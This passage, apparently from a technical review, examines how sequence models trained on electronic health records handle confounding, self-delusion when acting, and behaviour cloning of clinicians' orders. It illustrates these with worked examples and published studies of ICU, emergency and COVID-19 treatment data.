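The plain comparison makes treatment look worse than it is because the patients who had both rounds are mostly those whose tumours stayed large. Comparing patients with tumours of the same size removes that bias, but it also leaves out the benefit of the first round, which was to shrink tumours. The g-formula adjusts for tumour size when predicting the effect of the second round, but still includes the first round's effect on how many tumours are small. With both rounds, 70% of tumours are small, so the death rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%. With neither,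 30% are small, so the death rate is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48%.

### Self-delusion: a model that treats its own choice as evidence

In the cases so far, clinicians chose the recorded treatments. Another error arises when a sequence model chooses the treatment and then continues the record as though a clinician had chosen it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this error self-delusion and explain it with a game in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

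A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Every opened box in these records contains the prize, so the model predicts with probability 1 that an opened box will contain the prize, which is correct as long as the expert opens the box.

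Now the model has to play. It has no information about the boxes, so it imitates the expert by picking each with probability 1/2. Suppose it picks box 1. If the program adds this choice to the history like any other event, the model will again predict the prize with probability 1, although the true chance is 1/2. The expert's choice depended on the location of the prize, but the model's choice did not. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which leaves the probabilities of the two locations unchanged:

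p(prize | do(box 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The same thing happens in the cohort. Before any treatment, a patient has a 50% chance of being severely ill. If a clinician who has seen her gives the drug, that chance rises to 450/550, or 82%. If the model instead gives the drug at random, at the clinicians' overall rate of 55%, the chance stays at 50%. Yet the model's later predictions will assume it is 82%, and will include a 34.5% risk of death when the true risk is 25%. If the model happens to withhold the drug, it will predict a 10.2% risk when the true risk is 32%, which is the more dangerous error because it is falsely reassuring.

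The error also affects the model's next decision. Suppose there is a second decision, the patient's severity has not changed, and clinicians use the same rule as before. After giving the drug once, the model would give it again with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 77%. The figure should still be 55%, because the model's own first choice provided no information about her severity. After two doses, the model would act as if she had a 95% chance of being severely ill.

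Ortega and colleagues show this kind of repetition in a small experiment. A simulated expert chose the best of five options 60% of the time. The best option gave a reward with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. An imitator that counted its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong option in two of three runs of 20 rounds, even though it usually got no reward. An imitator that treated its choices as interventions tried more options at first and was mostly choosing the best one by the end of all three runs.

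This problem does not affect forecasts of usual care. When Comet generates an order inside a rollout, the order represents one that a clinician might give, and clinicians have reasons for their orders. It is therefore correct to continue the simulated record as if the patient were sicker. The problem arises when someone carries out the generated order on a real patient.

In the cohort, self-delusion and ordinary confounding in observational data come from the same gap in the records, so Ortega and colleagues' description of them as unrelated is too strong for medicine. The two problems do arise at different points. Confounding misleads an analyst who estimates a drug's effect from the records, even if no model ever treats anyone. Self-delusion arises when a model acts, and it distorts the choices even of a model that only imitates and does not estimate effects.

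Both errors also shrink when that gap closes. Ortega and colleagues note that self-delusion disappears if no hidden factor influences both actions and observations, and has little effect if the observations reveal the factor. Suppose a blood test had already put the probability of severe illness at 99%. Adding the drug to the history as if a clinician had chosen it would raise this only to 99.8%.

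When the factor stays hidden, *Shaking the foundations* proposes letting the model act during training while an expert who knows the factor states what they would have done at each point. In a hospital, clinicians at the bedside would comment on a treatment that a model had started. Old records cannot replace these clinicians, because a record stops matching the patient as soon as the model departs from what the recorded clinician did. Another record that begins with the model's choice may come from a different kind of patient. Ortega and colleagues regard learning such a policy from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem, even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of events.

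### Models that try to remove confounding

A separate line of research builds sequence models specifically to predict outcomes under alternative treatments. Some, such as G-Net (2021), use the g-formula. Others give more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their history, a method also used to evaluate policies. Still others are trained to produce a balanced summary of the patient's history.

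The Causal Transformer, published in 2022, belongs to the last group. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, one part of the network compresses the patient's history into a list of numbers, and another part predicts the next treatment from that list. Training adjusts the first part to make this prediction fail. If this works, treated and untreated patients look alike in the list. The network predicts outcomes from the list and the planned treatment.

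Whatever predicts treatment often predicts the outcome too, so a summary of the records cannot be both perfectly balanced and complete when clinicians treat sicker patients differently. Even if the cohort's records included severity, a summary that could not be used to predict who received the drug would have to leave out severity. The network would then predict 34.5% with the drug and 10.2% without, the same figures it was supposed to correct.

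CAETC, the model that Nguyen and colleagues propose, still makes the next treatment hard to guess from the summary, but it must also reconstruct the patient's current measurements and treatment from it, so the summary must retain some information about both. The model then uses the planned treatment to rescale and shift the numbers in the summary, which makes the treatment harder for the network to ignore.

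Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on measurements from intensive care patients, to which they added simulated outcomes and treatment effects. They trained each model on 2,000 patients and tested its predictions up to ten hours ahead under randomly chosen treatments. The plain LSTM, an older type of sequence network, did not correct for confounding.

| Model | Error one step ahead | Error ten steps ahead | Average over ten steps |
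|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no correction | 0.363 | 0.715 | 0.554 |
| Weighted network (RMSN) | 0.408 | 0.867 | 0.654 |
| Balanced LSTM (CRN) | 0.365 | 0.760 | 0.578 |
| Causal Transformer | 0.324 | 0.999 | 0.684 |
| CAETC, LSTM version | 0.330 | 0.702 | 0.535 |

All the earlier corrections made the average prediction worse than no correction. The Causal Transformer predicted one step ahead well but quickly lost accuracy over later steps, perhaps because transformers need data from more than 2,000 patients. CAETC's average error was only 3% lower than the plain network's. In the lung cancer simulation, too, the plain network did well when confounding was weak, and only CAETC stayed stable when it was strong. A method designed to correct for confounding therefore does not always predict better than an ordinary forecaster.

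### Why the tests use simulated patients

Real records contain only the outcome of the treatment each patient received, so nobody can check a model's forecast of what the other treatment would have done. In a simulation, researchers can run the same patient under both treatments and see both outcomes.

But a simulator settles in advance whether the records contain every reason for treatment, which is the hardest question in practice. In the lung cancer data, treatment depends on tumour size, which the models receive as an input. Success therefore shows that a method can correct for recorded reasons for treatment, but gives no information about unrecorded ones. With real intensive care outcomes, Nguyen and colleagues could score predictions only for the treatments that patients had received. CAETC's two versions had average errors of 7.41 and 7.45 on these, compared with 7.51 for the plain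 LSTM.

EHRFlow shows how well a model can do when the data contain no confounding. In *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026), Ruhrberg Estévez, Liu and colleagues represent the patient's state as a point that moves continuously through an abstract space. The network learns the point's velocity from the current state, the history and the length of the forecast, so it can predict the patient's state years ahead without generating every event in between.

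To test EHRFlow on a treatment, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues used Synthea, a rule-based simulator of patient records. They simulated 20,000 people aged 40 to 90 twice from the same starting point, once as usual and once without drugs for high blood pressure. In the simulator, treatment lowered systolic blood pressure by an average of 20.48 mmHg at the last reading within five years. EHRFlow's estimates of the reduction ranged from 18.41 to 20.41 mmHg. In the stricter version of the test, the training data included each patient either with or without treatment, but not both.

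A scrambled form of the patient's ID number determined whose records showed treatment, so treatment was assigned effectively at random. Conditioning and intervening then give the same answer, because treated and untreated patients differ only by chance. The result shows that EHRFlow can learn a large effect and carry it forward over years, as any treatment simulator must. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues say that it is not evidence that EHRFlow can estimate effects from observational records. In a harder test, simulated doctors would prescribe for reasons missing from the model's data.

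Farzi and colleagues went further towards real treatment data. They trained their model on participants in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease and predicted diagnoses for people who did and did not take statins, which lower cholesterol. Averaged over four visits, the F1 score was 0.768 on ordinary test patients, 0.663 in the group without statins and 0.384 in the statin group. Even a high score would have been limited evidence, since a model can predict how statin users fare without capturing the effect of statins. Farzi and colleagues call these checks indirect and acknowledge that unrecorded confounding may remain.

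A separate model tested overlap more directly by estimating each simulated patient's probability of receiving statins. Most of these probabilities lay between 0.40 and 0.55, well above the cut-off of 0.2. This suggests that the simulated patients resembled people who might or might not have received statins, as far as the recorded data can show.

### Editing a patient's timeline

Some researchers explore "what if" questions by changing an entry in the patient history they give to an ordinary timeline generator. In *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on about 340,000 patients of a Tokyo hospital and applied it to 195 COVID-19 admissions from 2023, a year they had kept out of the training data. They raised patients' age, C-reactive protein (CRP, a marker of inflammation) or creatinine (a marker of poor kidney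 function), and generated 256 seven-day timelines for each version.

Higher CRP led to more simulated deaths and more prescriptions of the antiviral drug remdesivir. Higher creatinine led to more deaths but fewer remdesivir prescriptions, consistent with advice at the time to use the drug cautiously in patients with kidney disease. Adding years to a patient's age had weaker effects, which were clearest for deaths when 15 years were added.

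We would expect these patterns from a good model of usual care. They show that the generator has learned which patients tend to die and whom doctors tend to treat. They don't show what would happen if someone changed a patient's CRP, which is a sign of inflammation much as the barometer reading is a sign of pressure. Akagi and colleagues checked their results against known clinical associations, but a model that had learned only associations would pass that check.

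They did not simulate alternative treatments, although their program could have done so. They write that simulating them requires "robust causal simulation modeling" and that researchers have no widely accepted way to evaluate the results. They found that patients with more inflammation were more likely both to receive remdesivir and to die, so inserting a remdesivir order into a timeline could make the simulated patient sicker even if the drug helps.

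### What larger models and richer records can repair

A larger model can estimate p(y | h, a) more accurately, especially when the relevant clues are scattered through long histories. If those clues include all the reasons for treatment, better forecasts also improve estimates of treatment effects. But for the cohort, a perfect model would converge on 34.5% and 10.2%. Next-event training doesn't discourage this, because the association between the drug and death is real and improves the forecast. Kaddour and colleagues call a model's reliance on such associations "a feature, not a bug."

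More patients of the same kind help just as little. In the cohort, 190 of the 550 treated patients died, but the records don't include how the other 450 would have fared with the drug. Treating everyone would give a death rate of 19% if none of those 450 would have died, and 64% if all of them would have. By the same reasoning, the rate with no one treated could be anywhere from 4.6% to 59.6%. The true rates, 25% with everyone treated and 32% with no one treated, lie inside these ranges, but so do rates that would make the drug harmful. With a bigger sample, the ends of the ranges could be estimated more precisely, but they would not move closer together.

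Richer records can do more, because they can include reasons for treatment that would otherwise go unrecorded. Adding severity to the cohort's records would be enough to recover 25% and 32% exactly. In real hospitals, notes and vital signs are obvious candidates to add, and Comet uses neither. The added information must be dated correctly, however. If doctors made a diagnosis after seeing how the patient responded to treatment, but the record dates it to admission, the history would include information about the treatment's effect.

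More detailed records also make treatments harder to compare, because the more completely a record explains clinicians' decisions, the fewer comparable patients received different treatments. Suppose the cohort's clinicians had given the drug to every severely ill patient and to no one else. Recording severity would then remove the confounding but leave no untreated severely ill patients to compare with the treated ones. Estimating the drug's effect would require treatment to vary for reasons unrelated to patients' prospects, as it does in a randomized trial.

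## Behaviour cloning: predicting what clinicians do

Behaviour cloning uses predictions of what clinicians will do as a policy, with a program taking or recommending the predicted actions. Predicting whether a clinician will order a treatment only requires knowing when clinicians usually order it, not why patients received it, which one must know to estimate the treatment's effect from records.

### The training loss

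A behaviour cloning model π gives each possible action a probability. Training minimises the loss

L(π) = − Σ_i Σ_t log π(a_{i,t} | h_{i,t})

where i runs over patients and t over the decisions in each patient's record. If the model gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that decision adds 0.11 to the loss. If it gave the action a probability of 0.1, the decision adds 2.30. With enough data, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which clinicians chose each action, so the ideal clone is the clinician policy p(a_t | h_t).

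This loss is the part of the next-event objective that covers clinicians' decisions, with the sign reversed, so a timeline generator such as Comet already contains a behaviour-cloned policy. The theoretical study *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that language models learn from the same kind of loss. The formula doesn't include patients' outcomes, so a decision that harmed a patient counts as much as one that saved a life.

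### Average, individual, sampled and most likely actions

Suppose again that 70 of 100 patients with a given history received ceftriaxone. The average clinician policy gives the drug a probability of 0.7, but one clinician's own policy may give it 1 or 0. A program that samples from the clone's prediction orders the drug for a random 70% of such patients, while one that always takes the most likely action orders it for all of them. Patients can fare very differently under the two programs, even though both use the same trained model.

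The table shows the results of both programs on the invented cohort of 1,000 patients, with and without severity in the records. The last column gives the expected share of patients for whom the clone and the clinician make the same choice.

| Who decides | Patients given the drug | Death rate | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 55% | 23.6% | |
| Clone without severity, sampling | 55% | 28.15% | 50.5% |
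| Clone without severity, likelier action | 100% | 25% | 55% |
| Clone with severity, sampling | 55% | 23.6% | 75% |
| Clone with severity, likelier action | 50% | 22% | 85% |

If the records omit severity, a sampling clone treats a random 55% of patients, and 0.55 × 25% + 0.45 × 32% = 28.15% of all patients die. The clinicians also treated 55%, but they mostly picked the severely ill. Because the clone copies how often they gave the drug but not their judgement about who needed it, about 45 more patients per 1,000 die. Better training would not help, because the clone's probability of 55% is perfectly calibrated and no model could predict the clinicians' decisions better from those records.

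A clone that always takes the likelier action treats everyone, and 25% of patients die. This does better than sampling only because the drug helps on average and slightly more than half of the patients received it. With this rule, better clinicians can produce a much worse clone. Suppose the clinicians gave the drug to 5% of the mildly ill instead of 20%. The death rate among their patients would fall from 23.6% to 23.15%. But only 47.5% of all patients would receive the drug, so the clone would withhold it from everyone, and the death rate under the clone would rise from 25% to 32%.

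A clone trained without data on severity can also fail in a new setting. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that imitation can produce catastrophic policies when a hidden factor is more or less common in the new setting than in the records. If only 10% of patients at another hospital were severely ill, 13% of patients would die if everyone received the drug, compared with 9.6% if no one did.

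If the records include severity, a clone that samples its actions from the predicted probabilities reproduces the clinicians' results exactly. A clone that always takes the more likely action does better, because most clinicians treat the severely ill and most don't treat the mildly ill. It follows the majority, so it avoids individual clinicians' departures from the best rule. This is the main argument for expecting a clone to improve on the people it copies, and some developers call it collective intelligence.

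The vote helps only if the majority is right. If clinicians gave the drug to 60% of mildly ill patients, 7.6% of all mildly ill patients would die, but a clone that chose the more common action would treat them all, and 10% would die. The vote also helps only if the minority had no good reason for deciding differently, such as a patient's allergy that is missing from the record.

### The UCSF emergency department model

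Knecht and colleagues trained what they call a large clinical behavioural model on 180,000 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The patients had common complaints such as chest pain, fever or shortness of breath. The model has 53 million parameters and predicts orders from among the 900 most common procedural ones. Its input is the earlier orders, 89 on average, and its output is the next set, three on average.

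The model assigned a mean probability of 0.005 to orders that clinicians placed next and 0.0005 to orders they did not. This tenfold difference shows that the model learned something about the usual sequence of emergency care. But 0.005 is only one in 200, and for about a fifth of the possible orders, the model's average probability was no higher when clinicians placed them than when they did not.

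The same model looks very different on other measures. The median order that clinicians placed ranked above 89% of the alternatives, which is around 95th out of about 900 possible orders. Clinicians next placed at least one of the model's ten most likely orders in 21% of cases with fewer than 50 earlier orders, and in 55% of cases with 400 or more.

Knecht and colleagues also report 99% accuracy for a group of orders that the model predicts especially well, meaning those with an average rank in the top ten. They suggest limiting the model's recommendations to such orders. However, they selected these cases by the orders that clinicians went on to place, which nobody would know in advance. The figure therefore does not measure how often a recommendation from this group would match what clinicians do.

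The model receives no test results, vital signs or notes. It can learn that a doctor ordered a scan, but it has to infer what the scan showed from the orders that followed. Knecht and colleagues did not test whether the predicted orders were appropriate or would improve patients' outcomes. They evaluated only the average policy and left fine-tuning on individual clinicians for later work.

### MIMIC-SEQ and the trouble with accuracy

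Liventsev and Fritz (2024), in *Intensive Care as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, describe the same three uses of one sequence model: simulating patients, predicting doctors' choices and recommending treatments. To support this approach, they converted MIMIC-IV into MIMIC-SEQ, a dataset of 481 million events from about 533,000 hospital admissions. The dataset has 87,899 event types because it treats even a pill and a tablet of the same drug as separate types.

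In one of Liventsev and Fritz's tests, a model receives the first day of a stay and predicts which events will occur on the second. They grouped the event types into broader categories and trained a simple network as a baseline. With 10 categories, its accuracy was 84.0% and its F1 score was 0.827. With 10,000 categories, accuracy rose to 99.6% but the F1 score fell to 0.589.

Accuracy is high because most of the 10,000 categories don't occur on a given day. The published scores imply that only about 0.6% do, so a model that predicted no events would be about 99.4% accurate. Liventsev and Fritz therefore advise against relying on accuracy. The F1 score doesn't measure only imitation either, because the events include heart rates and lab values as well as clinicians' orders.

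### Recent order-prediction studies

*ClinicNet* (Wang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) predicted which of 1,639 orders Stanford doctors would place within a day. The study compared these predictions with order sets, the checklists that hospital committees write for situations such as a pneumonia admission. At about the same recall (0.47 against 0.46), the model's precision was 0.32, compared with 0.15 for the order sets. A clone can thus offer a shorter list than an order set while covering about as many of the orders doctors place.

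In the newest large study, clinicians also judged the model's suggestions. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on primary care visits at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia. The dataset covers 707,598 visits by patients aged 65 or over. The network predicts 669 diagnoses and 1,000 orders, and its AUROC for orders was 0.812 on visits from a later year. When it suggested every order with a probability of at least 25%, about 35% of the suggestions matched orders the clinician had placed.

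Ten clinicians then reviewed 799 visits. For each visit they saw a list of diagnoses and orders from either a model or the original clinician, without knowing which. They marked the items they disagreed with and added any they thought were missing. The model's diagnoses did about as well as the clinicians'. Its orders drew about 1.3 more disagreements per visit than the clinicians', which was outside the margin of one that Streiffer and colleagues had set for equivalence. The model also suggested more orders (a median of six, against four), but the result was similar for the proportion of disagreements.

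Matching one clinician's orders is a strict standard, since another doctor might choose an equivalent blood test. The blinded review partly avoids this problem because reviewers could accept an order that the original clinician did not place. However, it still measures doctors' opinions of the orders rather than the effect of those orders on patients.

The choice of what to predict also matters. Zhang, Ling and colleagues (*Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments*, 2026) predicted whether patients would get at least one of 20 common tests, with an AUROC of 0.83 across 13,115 US visits. They hope such models will help reduce unnecessary testing. But their data show only whether someone ordered a test, so a model that copied clinicians perfectly would order the unnecessary tests too.

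Some records don't contain the clinicians' actions. Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, studied 78 children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. They inferred clinicians' adjustments from hourly changes in four variables. For example, if the pressure of oxygen in a child's arteries rose by more than 25 mmHg, they assumed a clinician had acted to raise it.

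Three of the four variables are measurements of the child's blood, which can change because the child gets better or worse. Clinicians directly control only the fourth, the concentration of oxygen supplied. The model may therefore be partly predicting how the child's condition changes, even though its developers trained it to predict what clinicians do.

### Cloning several kinds of expert

An average policy can combine the habits of clinicians who practise differently. Suppose half the doctors in a unit would give a patient 10 units of a drug and the other half would give 30. A model that predicts only the mean dose would recommend 20, which none of them would give. A model that predicts the whole distribution would avoid this, but sampling from it at every decision might still switch a patient between the two approaches.

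One remedy is to add a hidden variable z for the style of treatment. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) describes policies of this kind, which first draw z from the styles that fit the patient's state s and then choose an action:

π(a | s) = ∫ p(z | s) π(a | s, z) dz

In the example, z would indicate whether the doctor prefers the low or the high dose. Keeping z fixed throughout a patient's stay would make the clone's treatment consistent.

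*Modeling Diverse Treatment Policies from Observational Health Data* (Ejilemele, 2025), an MIT thesis, develops a method for learning such styles from records alone, without knowing how many there are. The method predicted the next action better than earlier methods on simulated patients and on MIMIC data. In the simulation, Ejilemele could also check the discovered styles against the experts that had generated the data. The true styles in MIMIC are unknown, so the evidence that the styles found there are clinically meaningful comes from inspecting plots.

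A style that a model finds in real records may also reflect differences between patients more than differences between doctors. In the cohort without severity, a model could divide the decisions into a "treating" style and a "withholding" style, even though every clinician followed the same rule.

### How a clone's errors compound

Errors build up in a clone's treatment decisions much as they do in a rollout. If the clone gives a patient too little fluid, her blood pressure may fall to a level that clinicians rarely allowed. The records contain few examples of how clinicians treated patients at that level, so the clone is more likely to make another mistake.

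*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows how quickly this can get worse. Suppose the clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each decision until its first mistake, then gets every later decision wrong. The first mistake comes at decision t with probability ε(1 − ε)^{t−1}, which makes H − t + 1 of the H decisions wrong. For small ε, the expected number of wrong decisions is about εH²/2.

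With ε = 1%, the clone gets an average of 0.53 decisions wrong in a course of 10 and 1.97 in a course of 20, so doubling the length almost quadruples the errors. If the clone could recover after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* gives a more favourable result for clones trained with the logarithmic loss. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

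D² ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n

D is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the clone's whole courses of action differ from the expert's. Π is the set of policies the model could learn, and n is the number of recorded courses. The formula does not include the number of decisions in a course. The older argument assumes a fixed error rate per decision, but the logarithmic loss scores whole courses, so a good score on long courses requires a very low error rate at each step.

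This guarantee assumes that the expert's policy is among those the model could learn. In the cohort whose records omit severity, it isn't, because no policy based on the recorded history can treat the severe patients differently from the mild ones. Real clinicians also vary in what they do, which requires a more complicated analysis.

Robotics researchers often reduce compounding errors with DAgger, in which an expert says what to do in the situations the clone reaches. Old patient records don't provide this guidance. Ejilemele instead adds to the training loss a term that accounts for the courses of treatment the clone would generate. Compounding errors are also less of a problem when a clinician approves each order, since she can correct a mistake before the next decision.

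### Copying the previous order

A clone can also learn the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of human driving, the light predicts braking well, so a clone may learn to brake only when the light is on. It then fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

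The driver's previous action can mislead a clone in the same way. de Haan and colleagues cite a driving-simulator experiment that compared a clone given the car's recent path with one that was not. The clone given the path predicted held-out driving better (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it had almost twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. It is still unsolved in robotics, where *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes it as "a standing hazard."

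Patient records offer many opportunities for such copying, because yesterday's order is often the best predictor of today's. If a patient receives an antibiotic from day 3 to day 7 of a ten-day stay, a clone that repeats the previous day's decision is wrong only on day 3, when treatment starts, and on day 8, when it stops, so it is 80% accurate. But if this clone ran the treatment itself, it would never start the antibiotic, and if a doctor started it, the clone would never stop it.

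Copying the previous order differs from the self-delusion described earlier, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about something hidden. A model can learn to copy even if the records contain every reason for treatment, because the previous order is easier to learn from than those reasons.

Several medical models receive clinicians' earlier actions as input. Wang and colleagues gave their model the number of times doctors had ordered each item in the past day, week and month. The sepsis policy in *ClinSDT* (2026) also receives earlier actions. *Large Language Model Distilling Medication Recommendation Model* (2024) notes that COGNet, a medication recommender, needs previous prescriptions to work because it explicitly copies drugs from earlier visits. Streiffer and colleagues found a similar dependence when predicting diagnoses. When they removed past diagnoses from the input,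 the average AUROC across diagnoses fell from 0.896 to 0.651.

Removing earlier orders from the input is not a good general solution, because doctors have medical reasons to continue a treatment. Patients should usually finish a course of antibiotics, and those doing well on a drug should often stay on it. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) instead uses a separate decision tree to predict whether a patient with rheumatoid arthritis or sepsis will switch treatment. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues likewise predict first whether a setting will change and then in which direction. Reporting accuracy separately for decisions where treatment changed would show when a clone only repeats earlier orders.

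Patient characteristics can mislead a clone too. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) gives the example of patients with an irrelevant second illness who happen to receive a treatment more often. A clone that uses that illness to predict treatment will undertreat patients at a hospital where fewer people have it. The paper's tests on intensive care records could only compare the clones' actions with the clinicians', because nobody could try the policies on the recorded patients.

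### Uses that don't require following the clone

A clone can be useful, for example as a baseline, even if nobody treats patients according to its predictions. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues present their ECMO model as a baseline. If a proposed policy differs from the clone's prediction for most patients, the policy's developers should be able to explain why.

Behaviour cloning can also describe how practice varies. Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, argues that an accurate and readable model of clinicians' decisions helps people understand and check current practice. Across several conditions, Matsson found that a few summaries of the patient's past, combined with the latest information, predicted treatment about as well as more opaque models. A hospital could use such a model to find the situations in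 which its doctors disagree most. It would then have to check whether differences between their patients explain the disagreement.

A clone can also flag unusual orders, which *PRISM* (2025) suggests as one application of a model of diagnostic steps. Suppose a program flagged a clinician's choice for review whenever the clone gave it a probability below 25%. In the cohort with severity recorded, it would flag the 50 severely ill patients who did not get the drug and the 100 mildly ill ones who did, who are exactly the patients whom the clinicians treated differently from the best rule. Without severity, both choices have probabilities above 25% for every patient, so the program would flag no one. The program would also flag a doctor who was right when most others were wrong, so a flag should prompt a question rather than an automatic correction.

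Many methods for evaluating a new policy from old records give more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual, so they need an estimate of how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment. This makes the clone's probabilities more important than its most likely action. If clinicians chose a treatment for 10% of similar patients but the clone estimates 5%, each patient who received it may count twice as much as they should. Even an accurate probability, such as the clone's 55% in the cohort without severity, does not remove confounding by unrecorded factors.

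## The risks of treating recorded clinician behaviour as the goal

A behaviour cloning model needs a score for how closely it matches clinicians. It is a short step from there to treating the score as a measure of good care, and some developers now train models to raise it. Written out in full, the argument for doing so is:

- Clinicians try to do what is best for their patients.
- Their choices draw on knowledge that nobody has written down.
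- The record contains these choices and the reasons for them.
- Therefore, the more often a model agrees with clinicians, the better its recommendations.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises are true, because clinicians can try to help and fail. A policy that perfectly copied the clinicians in the invented cohort would repeat their 16 avoidable deaths.

### Knowledge that only clinicians have

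Knecht and colleagues argue that textbooks, studies and guidelines contain only a tiny fraction of what matters for patient care, and that clinicians learn the rest through years of practice. If so, a model of clinicians' actions could pass on knowledge they never wrote down.

A clone can learn an unwritten rule if the record contains everything the rule depends on. If doctors have noticed that patients with a certain pattern of blood results do badly on a drug, their prescriptions will reflect it, even if no textbook mentions it. But a clone can't use something a doctor saw and nobody recorded, such as severity in the invented cohort.

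Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital. A program from the company K Health questions each patient by chat and suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and makes the final decisions. Joshua Pevnick, one of the study's senior authors, said physicians were better at "eliciting a more complete history," according to Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025). A model trained on coded records would miss whatever patients mentioned only in conversation.

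The same study gives reason to doubt that physicians' choices are a good target. Expert reviewers rated 67.1% of the physicians' decisions as optimal and 4.6% as potentially harmful, compared with 77.1% and 2.8% for the program. A program that matched these physicians at every visit would therefore give optimal advice only about two thirds of the time. The size of the gap is uncertain, because K Health paid for the study, its employees took part in the review, and the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the program. The comparison also left out 133 visits in which the program's confidence was too low for it to make full recommendations.

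### When most doctors make the same mistake

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many doctors tried hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. Zalocusky, Rizzo and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution of Treatment Patterns for Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19*, examined the records of 71,366 US hospital patients from late March to December 2020. In the first week, 87% of patients on ventilators received hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine. An imitative policy that was trained on that week's records and always took the more likely action would have given one of these drugs to every ventilated patient, repeating the mistake most doctors had made.

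Doctors soon stopped using hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. *Repeated cross-sectional analysis of hydroxychloroquine deimplementation in the AHA COVID-19 CVD Registry* covers 13,957 patients at 85 US hospitals. The table uses its figures to calculate how often two simple policies would have matched the doctors' decisions.

| Months of 2020 | Patients who received hydroxychloroquine | Agreement if a policy always gives it | Agreement if a policy never gives it |
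|---|---|---|---|
| March and April | 55.2% | 55.2% | 44.8% |
| May and June | 4.8% | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| July and August | 0.8% | 0.8% | 99.2% |

A policy of never giving the drug goes from matching clinicians' decisions less than half the time to matching them almost always, although neither the policy nor the drug changes. A clone trained on all six months of records without dates would assign a 37.6% probability to prescribing the drug, even for patients admitted in August, when almost no doctor still prescribed it.

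*Use of repurposed and adjuvant drugs in hospital patients with covid-19*, a multinational study, found that the rise in the drug's use coincided with regulatory approval and laboratory reports that it was active against the virus. The fall coincided with reports of safety problems and lack of effect.

The steroid dexamethasone had the opposite history. *Medication Use Patterns in Hospitalized Patients With COVID-19 in California* found that only 14 of 335 patients had received it before May 2020. In June, the Recovery trial reported that the drug reduced deaths, and by the end of the year about 40% of all patients to date had received it. *Trends in COVID-19 patient characteristics in a large electronic health record database* notes that the benefit was for patients on respiratory support.

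A program that recommended dexamethasone for such patients in April would have contradicted nearly all the doctors at these hospitals. The doctors did not yet have the trial's results, so their decisions were not careless. But a model trained only to agree with doctors cannot learn from a trial until the doctors change what they do.

### How order patterns go out of date

Practice also changes for more ordinary reasons. In *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, Chen, Goldstein and colleagues (2016) used Stanford hospital records to rank 1,270 clinical orders by how strongly they were associated with each common admission diagnosis. They compared rankings from 2009 data with rankings from 2012 data on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The scores were 0.67 for chemotherapy, 0.35 for pneumonia and 0.29 for joint pain.

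The 2009 pneumonia list included the flu drug oseltamivir, respiratory isolation and an influenza test, because of that year's swine flu pandemic. By 2012, the top six items were all antibiotics. For joint pain, an intravenous opioid and laxatives for opioid-induced constipation replaced tests for arthritis.

Requests for an orthopaedic consultation had become prominent among joint pain patients, which led Chen and colleagues to suspect that medical teams had taken over many of these patients from surgical teams. If so, the treatment an imitative policy recommends for a painful joint would depend partly on how the hospital assigned its staff. Individual staff also change quickly. Between 2010 and 2013, 29% to 41% of the clinicians who placed orders in a given year had placed none the year before.

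Chen and colleagues used the first four hours of about 26,000 admissions in 2013 to predict what doctors would order in the next 24 hours. With training data from 2012 instead of 2009, the share of the top ten suggestions that doctors ordered rose from 30% to 37%. Training on all four years from 2009 to 2012 worked no better than training on 2012 alone.

Recent data are therefore better for predicting orders, but recent orders aren't necessarily better for patients. A model trained on the 2012 data would predict more opioids for joint pain, and if doctors kept prescribing them, it would score well whether or not patients needed them.

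### Local habits and unequal treatment

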